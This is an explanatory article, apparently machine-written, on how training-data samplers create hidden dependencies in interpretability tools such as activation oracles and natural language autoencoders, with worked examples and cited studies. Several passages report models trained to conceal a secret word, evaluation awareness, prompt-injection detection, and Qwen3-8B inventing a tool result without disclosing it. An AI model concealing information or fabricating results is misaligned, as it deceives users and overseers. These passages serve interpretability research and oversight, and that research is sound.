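# How the sampling of training data creates hidden dependencies in interpretability tools

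## What is a hidden dependency on the training sampler?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, much of that work now depends on tools that are themselves machine-learning models. Researchers train such a tool on examples from the model they want to study (the *target model*), then use it to read that model. A piece of code called the *sampler* assembles the training examples by choosing the texts, the places in each text to read from, the questions, and the answers that count as correct. Anything the sampler does every time can become a condition the finished tool needs, even if nobody intended it. If the documentation does not mention the condition, the tool has a hidden dependency on its sampler.

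This problem occurs throughout machine learning. A classifier trained only on daytime photographs, for example, may do badly on photographs taken at night. The problem is harder to notice in interpretability tools because users can rarely check a tool's answers the way they can check a photograph's label. Nobody can tell by looking at four thousand numbers that a description of them is wrong.

### Tokens, layers and activations

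A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them. A layer consists of attention, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately.

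An *activation* is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model common in this literature, has 36 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 3,600 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Any tool that reads activations has to select a subset of them.

The choice of activations matters because each token in this type of model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the third token can hold information about only the first three tokens, while the activation at the last token can hold information about the whole text. The end of a text is therefore a natural place to read activations from.

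### Four kinds of tool

A *probe* takes in one activation and outputs a score or a category, such as how likely the text is to express a positive sentiment. It is usually a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights learned in training. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but not whether the target model uses it.

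A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) also takes in one activation. It outputs a list of strengths, nearly all zero, for thousands of learned features, and an approximate copy of the activation rebuilt from the few features with nonzero strengths. Training needs no labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature represents.

An *activation oracle* (AO) takes one or more activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training copies of the target model on about a million examples. The AI company Anthropic compares oracles to probes "on demand", since a probe handles only one property, while an oracle's user can ask about another by writing a new question. It also warns that an oracle may make its own inferences. For example, the target model might register several clues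 that a user is Irish without drawing that conclusion, and the oracle might then draw it.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as a round trip, and training rewards the two models for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The user reads the description without asking a question, and the description can contain invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a historical dynasty whose description names a king the text never mentioned.

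Oracles and natural language autoencoders are both *activation explainers*, language models that turn activations into text.

### What the sampler decides

The steps below follow one training example from start to finish. They are the steps Karvonen and colleagues use for a yes/no question, but the example sentence is made up.

1. The sampler draws a text and its label from a collection of film reviews: "The plot is thin but the cast is wonderful." The label is "positive".
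2. It picks a layer from a short list of permitted depths. Here it picks layer 18, halfway through Qwen3-8B.
3. It picks how many positions to read and where. Here it takes three neighbouring tokens close to the end, "cast", "is" and "wonderful".
4. The target model processes the whole sentence, and the code copies out the three activations.
5. The code writes the oracle's prompt, which consists of the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are the placeholders. The review itself appears nowhere in the prompt.
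6. As the oracle processes the prompt, the code adds each copied activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer.
7. The correct answer is "Yes", and training nudges the oracle's weights to make that answer more likely.

The addition in step 6 follows a simple formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h and then adds it to h. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the rescaling removes these differences. It also discards the original length of v.

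At nearly every step, the code either draws at random or creates a regularity by doing the same thing each time. Some of these regularities are deliberate, but others are programming accidents that nobody would think to mention in a paper. For example, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adapted the original oracle code to a newer model and found that the routine for collecting activations from several layers took a window shifted by one position.

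Samplers for other tools hold different properties of the training data constant. The sampler for the natural language autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) takes web documents of at least 128 tokens, truncates them at 1,024 and selects ten positions in each. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a tool that compresses activations into a few concepts and predicts text from them. Its sampler splits each web passage into a beginning, a middle and an end, and the tool predicts the end using activations from only the middle.

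The finished tool then goes to people who did not write the sampler. Each time they use it, they make a *query*, which consists of the activations they supply, the number and order of those activations, and any question they ask. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, a query consists of one activation from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model, plus the question whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. Their oracle followed the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, so it also inherited whatever that recipe did in every training example.

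### The definition

A hidden dependency is a condition that

- held in every training example,
- the tool needs in order to work, and
- the tool's documentation does not state.

"Every" is meant strictly. If a sampler includes the final token in 95% of a million examples, the tool still trains on 50,000 examples without it, which gives it some pressure to handle such cases. At 100% there are no such examples, and training never tests the tool on queries outside the *support*, the set of queries that the sampler can produce.

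The tool's need for the regularity is the part people are most likely to assume without evidence. Many regularities do no visible harm. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original target model, yet the oracles could also read versions of that model that had been trained further. On models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The mismatch may still have reduced the oracle's accuracy, but it did not need to read the original model's activations to work.

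It is less clear whether contiguity is a hidden dependency. When the same recipe supplies several activations, it takes them from neighbouring tokens. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, switched to a random subset of positions and found no significant change in their evaluation scores. This suggests that the choice between neighbouring and random positions makes little difference in training. However, they did not directly test whether an oracle trained on neighbouring tokens needs them, which would mean querying it with scattered ones.

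A condition stated in the documentation is an ordinary limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their verbalizer takes one activation from one chosen layer, so a user who supplies a different layer has been warned. Descriptions of training are often less helpful. Karvonen and colleagues report in an appendix that for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, the single-activation classification examples used only the final token in both training and evaluation. A reader learns what the sampler did but not whether the oracle depends on it, and scores from the final token can't show whether the oracle works at other positions.

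### A constructed example

Suppose a team trains a decoder to answer questions about restaurant reviews using a target model's activations. For each training example, the sampler picks four token positions at random and adds the final token as a *baseline position*, a reference point for the other four. The decoder does very well when the team tests it on new reviews with the same sampler.

A user then wants to know how early in a review the target model represents that the writer liked the food. The user gives the decoder the activations at tokens 5 to 8, leaving out the final token to test what the model represents before the end. The decoder answers "No", as fluently as ever. The user tries later and later windows, and the answer stays "No" until the window includes the final token, when it changes to "Yes". This seems to show that the target model represents the writer's opinion only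 at the end.

But the final token's activation draws on the whole review, so the decoder may have relied on it alone throughout training and never learned to use the other four. Or the decoder may have learned to compare the four with the baseline, and now has nothing to compare them with. In either case, the user has mistaken an effect of the sampler for a fact about the target model.

This example is invented, and no published case matches it exactly, but two published samplers vary something that a simpler sampler would have held fixed. Karvonen and colleagues vary the position in their classification examples because they found that always selecting the same one led to "brittle generalization", though they give no figures for how brittle. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder on conversations in which an instruction tells the target model to behave in some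 way, such as talking like a pirate, and asked the decoder about the behaviour. As Karvonen and colleagues describe the method, some examples supplied activations from the instruction alone and others only from the conversation after it, so the decoder also had to answer without the instruction's own tokens. The activations of later tokens still contain some information about the instruction, because attention has brought it forward.

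### What a hidden dependency is not

Three other faults can produce the same wrong answer, and each calls for a different repair.

A hidden dependency can arise even when every label is correct. It differs in this way from a labeling error, the most obvious flaw in training data. If the film-review collection marks an enthusiastic review as negative, the tool learns something false about the kind of query it trained on, and correcting the label fixes the error.

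An oddity in the tool's output may also come from the target model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions from their autoencoder suggested that the model was relying on weak, misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The descriptions correctly reflected a spurious correlation that the target model had learned, so changing the tool to remove the oddity would have hidden a real defect.

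Lastly, the information may be missing from the activations that the user supplies. No tool can read the ninth token of a text from the activation at the fifth, and an oracle that uses the formula above can't report how long an activation vector was, however its training data was sampled. Real cases are less clear-cut. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its own reasoning. The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when the oracle was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over tens of tokens. This seems a better explanation than a dependency on long inputs, because the oracle was trained on single activations as well as runs of them.

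In the restaurant example, whether "No" is an error depends on where the praise appears in the review. If the review opens with "Lovely food", the information is probably in the activations at tokens 5 to 8 and the decoder failed to read it. If the praise doesn't come until the last sentence, "No" is a good answer.

### Kinds of regularity

Regularities take a handful of forms, and the table gives an example of each and a query that would break it. One example is constructed, and the rest describe what real samplers do. Including a regularity in the table does not mean that the tool fails without it.

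| Regularity | Example | A query that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Always present | The final token, in the constructed restaurant decoder | Early tokens alone |
| Never present | Positions beyond token 1,024, in the training data of *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* | A token deep inside a long transcript |
| Always together | Karvonen and colleagues pair their classification questions with activations from near the end of a text | The same question about a token in the middle |
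| Always in the same order | In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, the text to predict always follows the activations | A request for the text that came before |
| Always the same length | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supply one activation per description | An average of the activations across a sentence |

One line of code can create several hidden dependencies at once. If a sampler always takes the last four tokens in reading order, every training example has four tokens in that order, includes the final token, and omits the opening of any longer text. A user who supplies three tokens from the middle of a document breaks at least two of these regularities, the length and the presence of the final token. If the tool then gives a bad answer, the user can't tell from it which regularity the tool needed.

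## Why does training leave the dependency in place?

If the restaurant decoder were trained on ten times as many reviews for ten times as long, its training data would still include no example without the final token.

### The support argument

Training adjusts a tool f to reduce its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong one answer is:

L(f) = average of loss(f(q), correct answer to q), over queries q from the sampler

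The training loss averages only over queries in the support, so two tools that give the same answers to those queries have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Their held-out losses are also equal if the held-out set comes from the same sampler, because the queries are of the same kind even though the reviews are new.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, write this out for a simple case. Each input x is a list of +1s and −1s, and one entry, xᵢ, is +1 in every training example. If f is the correct function, then so far as the training data can show, this function is just as good:

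f(x) + (1 − xᵢ) · Δ(x)

Δ can be any function because the factor multiplying it, 1 − xᵢ, is zero throughout training. When a user supplies an input with xᵢ = −1, that factor becomes 2 and the output can be anything.

Practical systems do differ in this way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models for medical imaging, language and other tasks, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models scored about equally on held-out data but diverged when tested under conditions that data did not cover. Two teams could likewise run the same code for an interpretability tool, report the same accuracy, and get tools that give different results on early tokens.

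### A worked example

Suppose a decoder has to estimate a single number s, such as how much the writer of a review liked the food. Across reviews, s has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The decoder receives two activations, simplified here to one number each:

- the baseline activation, b = s + noise of variance 0.1
- another activation, a = s + noise of variance 0.4

The two noises are independent and average zero. The best linear decoder weights each input by its precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. That gives 10 for b and 2.5 for a. The spread of s itself adds a precision of 1, which pulls the estimate towards the average, so the total is 13.5:

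estimate = (10/13.5) b + (2.5/13.5) a = 0.741 b + 0.185 a

The mean squared error is 1/13.5, or 0.074.

Now a user leaves out the baseline, and the code fills its slot with zero. The decoder still multiplies a by 0.185, which is far too little now that a is the only evidence. The error becomes

(1 − 0.185)² × 1 + 0.185² × 0.4 = 0.678

Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a alone contains less information than a and b together. Refitting the decoder to a alone gives a best weight of 1/1.4, or 0.714, and an error of 0.286, the lowest any linear decoder can reach using only a.

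| Decoder | Activations supplied | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both | 0.074 |
| Refitted to the other activation | Other activation only | 0.286 |
| Original | Other activation only, zero in the baseline slot | 0.678 |

The total rise of 0.604 is therefore the sum of 0.212 from lost information (0.286 − 0.074) and 0.392 from the dependency (0.678 − 0.286). A better decoder could remove the rise from the dependency, but removing the rise from lost information would require more activations.

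The problem is the weight on a, which suits a decoder that also has b. The zero in the empty slot is not the cause, since any other constant k would add (0.741k)² to the error.

A slightly more elaborate decoder would avoid the problem by using the original formula when the baseline is present and 0.714a when it is missing. In the form that Abbe and colleagues use, this decoder is the original plus (1 − m) · 0.529a, where m is 1 when the baseline is present and 0 when it is missing. Both decoders have an error of 0.074 on the training data and on any held-out set from the same sampler, so the team can't use either score to choose the one that would work for this user.

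### When the baseline only cancels something out

A decoder can depend even more heavily on a baseline that contains no information about the answer. Suppose all activations from a text share a context offset c, which reflects something like the text's topic and is unrelated to s. The offset has mean 0 and variance 9. The baseline is b = c, and the other activation is a = c + s.

The best decoder subtracts b from a, and since a − b = s, its error is 0. If the user leaves out the baseline and zero takes its place, the decoder outputs c + s, and its error is the variance of c, which is 9. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The best decoder refit to a alone multiplies a by 0.1 and has an error of 0.9.

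Lost information therefore accounts for 0.9 of the rise and the dependency for 8.1. Even the refitted decoder is barely better than guessing, so the user could not have learned much about s from a alone. But a good tool would have output a value close to zero to indicate uncertainty, whereas this one presents the topic of the review as the writer's opinion. A probe for s would find nothing in the baseline, so a researcher who tested the baseline by itself could reasonably conclude that it was safe to drop.

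### The same split in real networks

Language models provide a close parallel. Developers often start every text with the same beginning-of-sequence token, which therefore contains no information about the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained small models of about 120 million parameters with and without such a token fixed in first place. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

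| Training data | Loss with the token first | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token always first | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Token not fixed in first place | 2.69 | 2.70 |

The second model corresponds to the refitted decoder. It reaches 2.70 from the text alone, so almost all of the first model's rise of 4.87 is due to dependency. Barbero and colleagues explain that attention heads must always attend to something, and that attending to the special token is harmless because it adds very little to the other activations. When the token is missing, heads that would otherwise do almost nothing mix information between the other tokens. Released models may be less fragile than these small ones, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that removing the token affects only their shallowest layers.

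Image classifiers show a similar split. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) started with a network that classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the images still contained much useful information. Lost information explains about 13 points of the 76-point drop, and the original network's unfamiliarity with such images explains the other 63.

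Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network is a different network and may use information that the original ignored. Refitting therefore measures what can be predicted from the inputs, not how the original network used them. It is still hard to do without. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by examining a popular alternative, which shuffles one input among the examples and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling creates combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, so part of the rise comes from the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Comparison with a refit can also expose dependencies in finished interpretability tools, but it requires another training run.

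Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a method for parts inside a network that needs less computation. Researchers often estimate how much a part matters by setting its output to zero. Li and Janson point out that this can do harm both by deleting information and by inserting a misleading value, which they call "spoofing". They instead replace the output with the constant that does the least harm. In GPT-2 small, on a task about which of two people receives an object, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median part. But this method doesn't refit anything. In the worked example, zero is already the best constant, so the method would leave the error at 0.678 and would not reveal the dependency.

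### Which solution does training find?

The support argument does not show which of the equally good tools training will produce. That depends on things other than the data, such as the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many examples of this under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In its simplest demonstration, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, size or location, and testing it on held-out pictures with the same layout can't reveal which. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy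 fell to chance, because it had learned location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it processes every part of a picture in the same way.

Some hidden dependencies are shortcuts. If the restaurant decoder reads only the final token, it uses an easier method than the one its makers intended. The two linear decoders, by contrast, rely on the baseline because that is the best strategy for the queries they trained on. A tool may therefore have a hidden dependency even if its team finds no shortcut in it.

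Abbe and colleagues found that when more than one function fits the training data, several kinds of network tend towards the one with the least weight on complicated terms, meaning those that multiply many inputs together. They prove this for some simple networks and observe it in experiments with one type of transformer, the family of networks that includes language models. One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, in which the first two never both vote no in the training data. The simplest function that fits this data returns "yes" when the first two vote no and the third votes yes, although the majority voted no.

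By the same reasoning, a decoder that always had its baseline in training would probably not learn a separate rule for an empty slot, because that rule needs an extra term, (1 − m) · a. The theory only suggests this, because it covers inputs with two possible values, and activations can take many more. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) shows that the preference can break down for other inputs.

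Experiments on training data give more direct evidence that accidental regularities shape what a model learns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) reports that Tülu 3, an open language model, often ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in 93% of the training answers to problems in that format, across more than 100,000 examples. The researchers deleted the phrase from those examples and trained again, and the new model never used it. When they mixed edited and unedited examples, how often the phrase appeared depended on the mixture. Since nothing else in the examples had changed, the phrase's presence in this data must have caused the model to use it.

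This experiment shows a habit, since nothing suggests that Tülu 3 needed the phrase to solve the problems. Another experiment by Murray and colleagues comes closer to showing a failure. About 250 training examples contained questions about when someone invented something they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct answer rejected the premise. Tülu 3 then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing such examples or adding questions with true premises made these false denials less common. Murray and colleagues did not test activation oracles, but these are also language models further trained on a particular collection of examples, so it would be surprising if they were immune.

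### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

A sampler that breaks its own regularity only occasionally can still leave the dependency in place. Suppose the sampler in the first worked example omits the baseline from 1% of examples. The failure now counts towards the average loss, but with a weight of only 1%. A linear decoder with one fixed weight per input must use the same weights with and without the baseline, and the best weights are 0.727 for the baseline and 0.2 for the other activation. Its error without the baseline falls only from 0.678 to 0.656. More data would not help, because these are already the best weights for that sampler.

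A more flexible decoder could learn to switch formulas and reach 0.286. But switching would lower its average loss by only about 0.004 (1% of 0.392), so the training signal for learning to switch is weak.

Training can also be slow to undo what it learned first. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies classifiers with one feature that always gives the right label and another that gives it in a fraction p of the training examples. The classifier could ignore the unreliable feature, but the first training steps increase the weight on it in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.98 when the feature is right 99% of the time. Later steps can reverse this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The unreliable feature's influence, relative to the reliable one's, fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.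 At that rate, the influence that remains after a thousand steps would not halve until step one million.

The theorem is about linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw the same effect in neural networks. They began with equal numbers of images that followed and broke a misleading pattern, then duplicated the ones that followed it until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks relied more on the pattern after this change, even though the dataset still contained the same distinct images.

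The number of exceptions needed to weaken a model's reliance on a pattern varies a great deal. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other. Only 727 of the 393,000 examples broke this pattern completely, meaning that the second sentence did not follow even though all its words appeared in the first. The best pretrained model still scored 77.1% on a test made to defeat the pattern, against 49.9% for a model without pretraining. Most of the pretrained models fell to roughly chance when Tu and colleagues removed the examples that most strongly broke the pattern, but not when they removed the same number of random examples. On a second task, recognising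 paraphrases, 247 exceptions among 364,000 examples were too few, and no model reached 43% on the corresponding test. Those exceptions involved longer and more complex sentences.

The exceptions also took longer to learn. On the first task, overall accuracy levelled off after about five passes through the data, but accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. A team that stops training when its held-out score flattens may stop too early to benefit from the exceptions it included.

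A model can learn a pattern from very rare examples when the pattern is easy to pick out. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data were about the model's identity. Those were enough to teach it that Ai2 had made it, and it sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models too. An empty slot with its own distinctive marker might be similarly easy to learn about, but a missing final token seems likely to be harder when nothing marks its absence.

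### Why a pretrained decoder may still cope

The training data do not determine what a tool does outside their support, but this does not mean that the tool will fail there. A linear decoder has only its fitted weights, whereas an activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The oracle can therefore already process activations similar to those it will receive, from texts of many lengths and subjects, and some of this ability may carry over to queries that the sampler never produced.

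Karvonen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their oracles could read the activations of models that had received further training. They could also read the difference between the activations of two versions of a model on the same prompt, although they had never trained on differences. For example, an oracle could identify from an innocuous prompt that one version had received extra training on risky financial advice. A wider variety of training tasks also helped. Ten of the twelve combinations of target model and test gave their best results with the full training mixture.

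Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle can achieve such successes without reading the target model's internal state. It can use *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and then answering from that text. On many questions this gives the same answers as a true reading of the activations, so the two are hard to tell apart. But text inversion can't easily explain how an oracle names a secret word that never appears in the text, so the secret-word results are stronger evidence than most.

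Tu and colleagues were less hopeful about pretraining. In their experiments, it helped models learn from a few exceptions but not extrapolate to patterns they had never seen. Their models were much smaller than current ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. The type of mismatch probably matters too. Further training often changes a model's activations only modestly, so an oracle may be able to treat them as slightly unusual versions of familiar ones. Losing a baseline that cancels out an offset is a much bigger change. No decoder can recover s from c + s alone, so pretraining could at most help it give a cautious answer instead of a wildly wrong one.

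Training on a narrow sampler can also weaken abilities that a decoder started with. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) finds that fine-tuning all of a network's layers changes its representations of inputs like the training data more than its representations of other inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed representations and may no longer suit the others. As a result, these networks can do worse on inputs very different from the training data than networks in which only the final layer was trained. An activation oracle's held-out score can therefore rise while its answers to every query outside the support get worse.

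## What happens when an explainer gets other positions or layers than in training?

To query an activation oracle, a user has to choose which token positions to read and at which layer. The sampler made these choices for each training example. If the user's choice matches none of those made in training, the support argument gives no reason to trust the answer. However, several groups have tried such queries, and explainers often work on them.

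### What the original recipe covers

Karvonen and colleagues take their examples equally from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. The positions depend on the training task.

| Training task | Examples | Positions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text before or after the activations | 600,000 | Half: one token. Half: a run of 1 to 50 neighbouring tokens |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Two thirds: one token, 1 to 5 tokens before the end. One third: a run of 1 to 50 tokens that stops 1 to 5 tokens before the end |
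| Open-ended questions about an instruction to the target model | 64,000 | Half: every token of one part of the conversation. Half: a run of 1 to 3 tokens that stops 1 to 10 tokens before the end |

Slightly more than half of the million examples therefore supply a single activation. The others supply neighbouring tokens, all from the same layer.

The classification task uses a range of 1 to 5 tokens because a fixed position had led to the "brittle generalization" mentioned earlier. That remark describes a position dependency in a real oracle, but it doesn't specify whether the oracle failed two tokens away from its usual position or only in the middle of a text. The paper's other tests don't settle this either. All seven held-out classification tests read the activation one token before the end-of-sequence token, a position the sampler covers. The comparison of token choices is only between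 supplying one activation and supplying all of them.

The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 held more things constant. It trained on only one middle layer and always used the final token for single-activation classification. Classification examples with several activations used two to five, ending somewhere in the last ten positions. It also learned to predict only earlier text.

The Haiku oracle had mixed results on generalisation. For the PersonaQA test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The Haiku oracle answered 35% of these questions correctly, against about 14% for the oracles of the open models. It did rather badly on held-out classification, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to their choice of learning rate. Because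 this oracle also differed from the others in its target model and in how it received activations, we can't infer much from either result about the effect of fixed positions.

A sampler that always takes the final token can still cover a wide range of positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start training their autoencoders on activations from the final token of text snippets, after cutting each snippet at a random point. Later tokens can't affect an activation, so the last activation of a shortened text is the same as the one at that position in the full text. Their sampler therefore reaches positions throughout a document, unlike an oracle that always reads the end of a complete review.

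### Training at a few fixed positions

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing whether a skill learned at fixed positions carries over to others. They worked with *Taboo* models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For each position, they subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder. They then trained the autoencoder further, rewarding it for naming the secret word.

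For Qwen2.5-7B, the Taboo examples came from two positions, a quarter and half of the way through the user's prompt. The rest of the training data was word analogies, read at two other fixed positions. On seven Taboo models whose words were not in the training data, the share of descriptions naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, averaged over all positions. The improvement extended to the rest of the user's prompt and to most of the tokens that open the assistant's turn. No position got worse, but positions where the autoencoder had never named the word before this training did not improve.

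The same experiment on Gemma-3-12B went less well. The Taboo examples came from a single token in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. The share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and recovery at one position fell by 11.9 percentage points. This looks more like brittle generalisation. However, a token before the user's message has the same activation whatever the user asks, so the six Taboo models in training supplied only six distinct differences, which may be too few at any position.

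Both autoencoders had already been trained on activations from throughout ordinary texts. The Qwen result shows that narrow training after broad training doesn't necessarily spoil a tool. An oracle trained only on a narrow set of positions could still behave quite differently.

The positions that stayed unreadable might contain nothing to read. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show how unevenly information can be spread. They generated descriptions for every token in a large set of transcripts, 4.7 million in all. Some transcripts contained a prompt injection, a planted instruction that tries to divert the model from its task. Tokens inside the planted instruction produced descriptions of the attack 13 to 66 times as often as tokens outside it. The autoencoders' sampler had no information about planted instructions,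 so it is unlikely to have caused this pattern. A tool that gives useful answers at only a few positions may therefore be reading the target model accurately, because the model holds the information only there.

### How many activations to supply

The number of activations can matter as much as their positions. Bauer and colleagues varied the number of activations they gave the original oracle on the task described earlier, in which the oracle must explain why Qwen3-8B is about to revise its own reasoning.

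| Activations supplied | Mean correctness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Final token only | 1.26 |
| Last 5 tokens | 1.54 |
| Last 20 tokens | 1.94 |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.10 |

Bauer and colleagues did not train a second oracle on single activations for this task, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 2.10 to 1.26 comes from lost information and how much from dependency on how the training data was sampled. Lost information fits the gradual change in score fairly well. The four tokens before the last one add 0.28, the next fifteen add 0.40 and the thirty before those add only 0.16, as one would expect if clues were scattered through the text. Some of the rise may also come from text inversion, which gets easier with more activations. The oracle needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B itself answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better than Qwen3-8B.

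But the recipe also gives some reason to suspect a dependency, because single activations are common in training but rarely come with this kind of question. The recipe's open-ended questions about the target model all come from the smallest of the three tasks. About 11,000 of that task's examples, or 1% of the whole training set, supply a single activation, while 32,000 supply activations from every token of a passage. As in the worked example where 1% of examples lacked the baseline, training therefore puts little pressure on the oracle to learn a separate way of answering from a single activation. Lost information still seems the more likely main cause, but the evidence against a dependency is weaker than the overall proportion of single-activation examples suggests.

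Extra activations can also make answers worse. When Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracles for the secret words of Taboo models, a single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than the activations of the whole prompt. An oracle trained only on the open-ended questions had an accuracy of 21.6% with the single activation and 4.4% with all of them. It seems likely that the oracle failed to pick out the one useful activation from the rest. No information was lost, since the whole prompt includes that token, and a dependency on short inputs doesn't explain the drop well, since half of that oracle's training examples supplied every token of a passage. On a test of whether a model had secretly learned its user's gender, narrowing the input to the last ten tokens also raised accuracy, but only from 97.0% to 99.5%.

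### Averages the tool never trained on

A natural language autoencoder normally accepts only one activation, so a user who wants to cover a long passage with less compute might average the activations across it. Such an average falls outside the range of activations the autoencoder is usually trained on. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these averages on Qwen3-8B and found that the effect of averaging depends on what the user is looking for.

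On Taboo models, the autoencoder named the secret word less often as the average covered more tokens. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool and invented a result without saying so. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the invention more often as the average widened, but less often once it extended past the invented passage. Bazzani and Mossing explain both results by where the information is. Averaging dilutes the secret word because it is readable mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Signs of invention are present throughout the invented passage, so they remain in the average while unrelated details that differ from token to token cancel out.

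The researchers also trained a version of the autoencoder that received averages over 4 to 256 tokens in a quarter of its training examples. This comes close to the refitting test described in the previous section, because both versions can be given the same average, and therefore the same information. With wide averages, the new version did better at naming secret words and at describing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The older version's poor results on those two tests were therefore partly due to its unfamiliarity with averages, and not only to dilution.

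The new version's advantage may not come entirely from practice with averages, because it was also better at naming secret words from single activations, which Bazzani and Mossing can't explain. They do not report a similar gain on the invented results. This makes sense if the older version had little trouble with averages in which the relevant information was strong.

### Neighbouring or scattered tokens

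All of the recipe's million examples use neighbouring tokens, making this one of its strictest regularities. If regularities usually became dependencies, we would expect some sign of a dependency here.

Bauer and colleagues replaced the runs of neighbouring positions with random subsets of positions and found no significant change, but they give no figures for this comparison. On AObench, their collection of tests for activation oracles, the original recipe scores 0.244, and they report differences of about 0.03 for other changes to the recipe. A large effect would probably have been visible, although an average over many tests can hide a loss on one of them.

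The oracle's input format may partly explain the result. The prompt lists the placeholders side by side without giving each activation's position in the text, so a scattered selection resembles a run of neighbours whose contents are somewhat less alike than usual. That would be a much milder change than removing a token that was always present. This comparison still isn't the direct test described earlier.

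### Layers outside the training set

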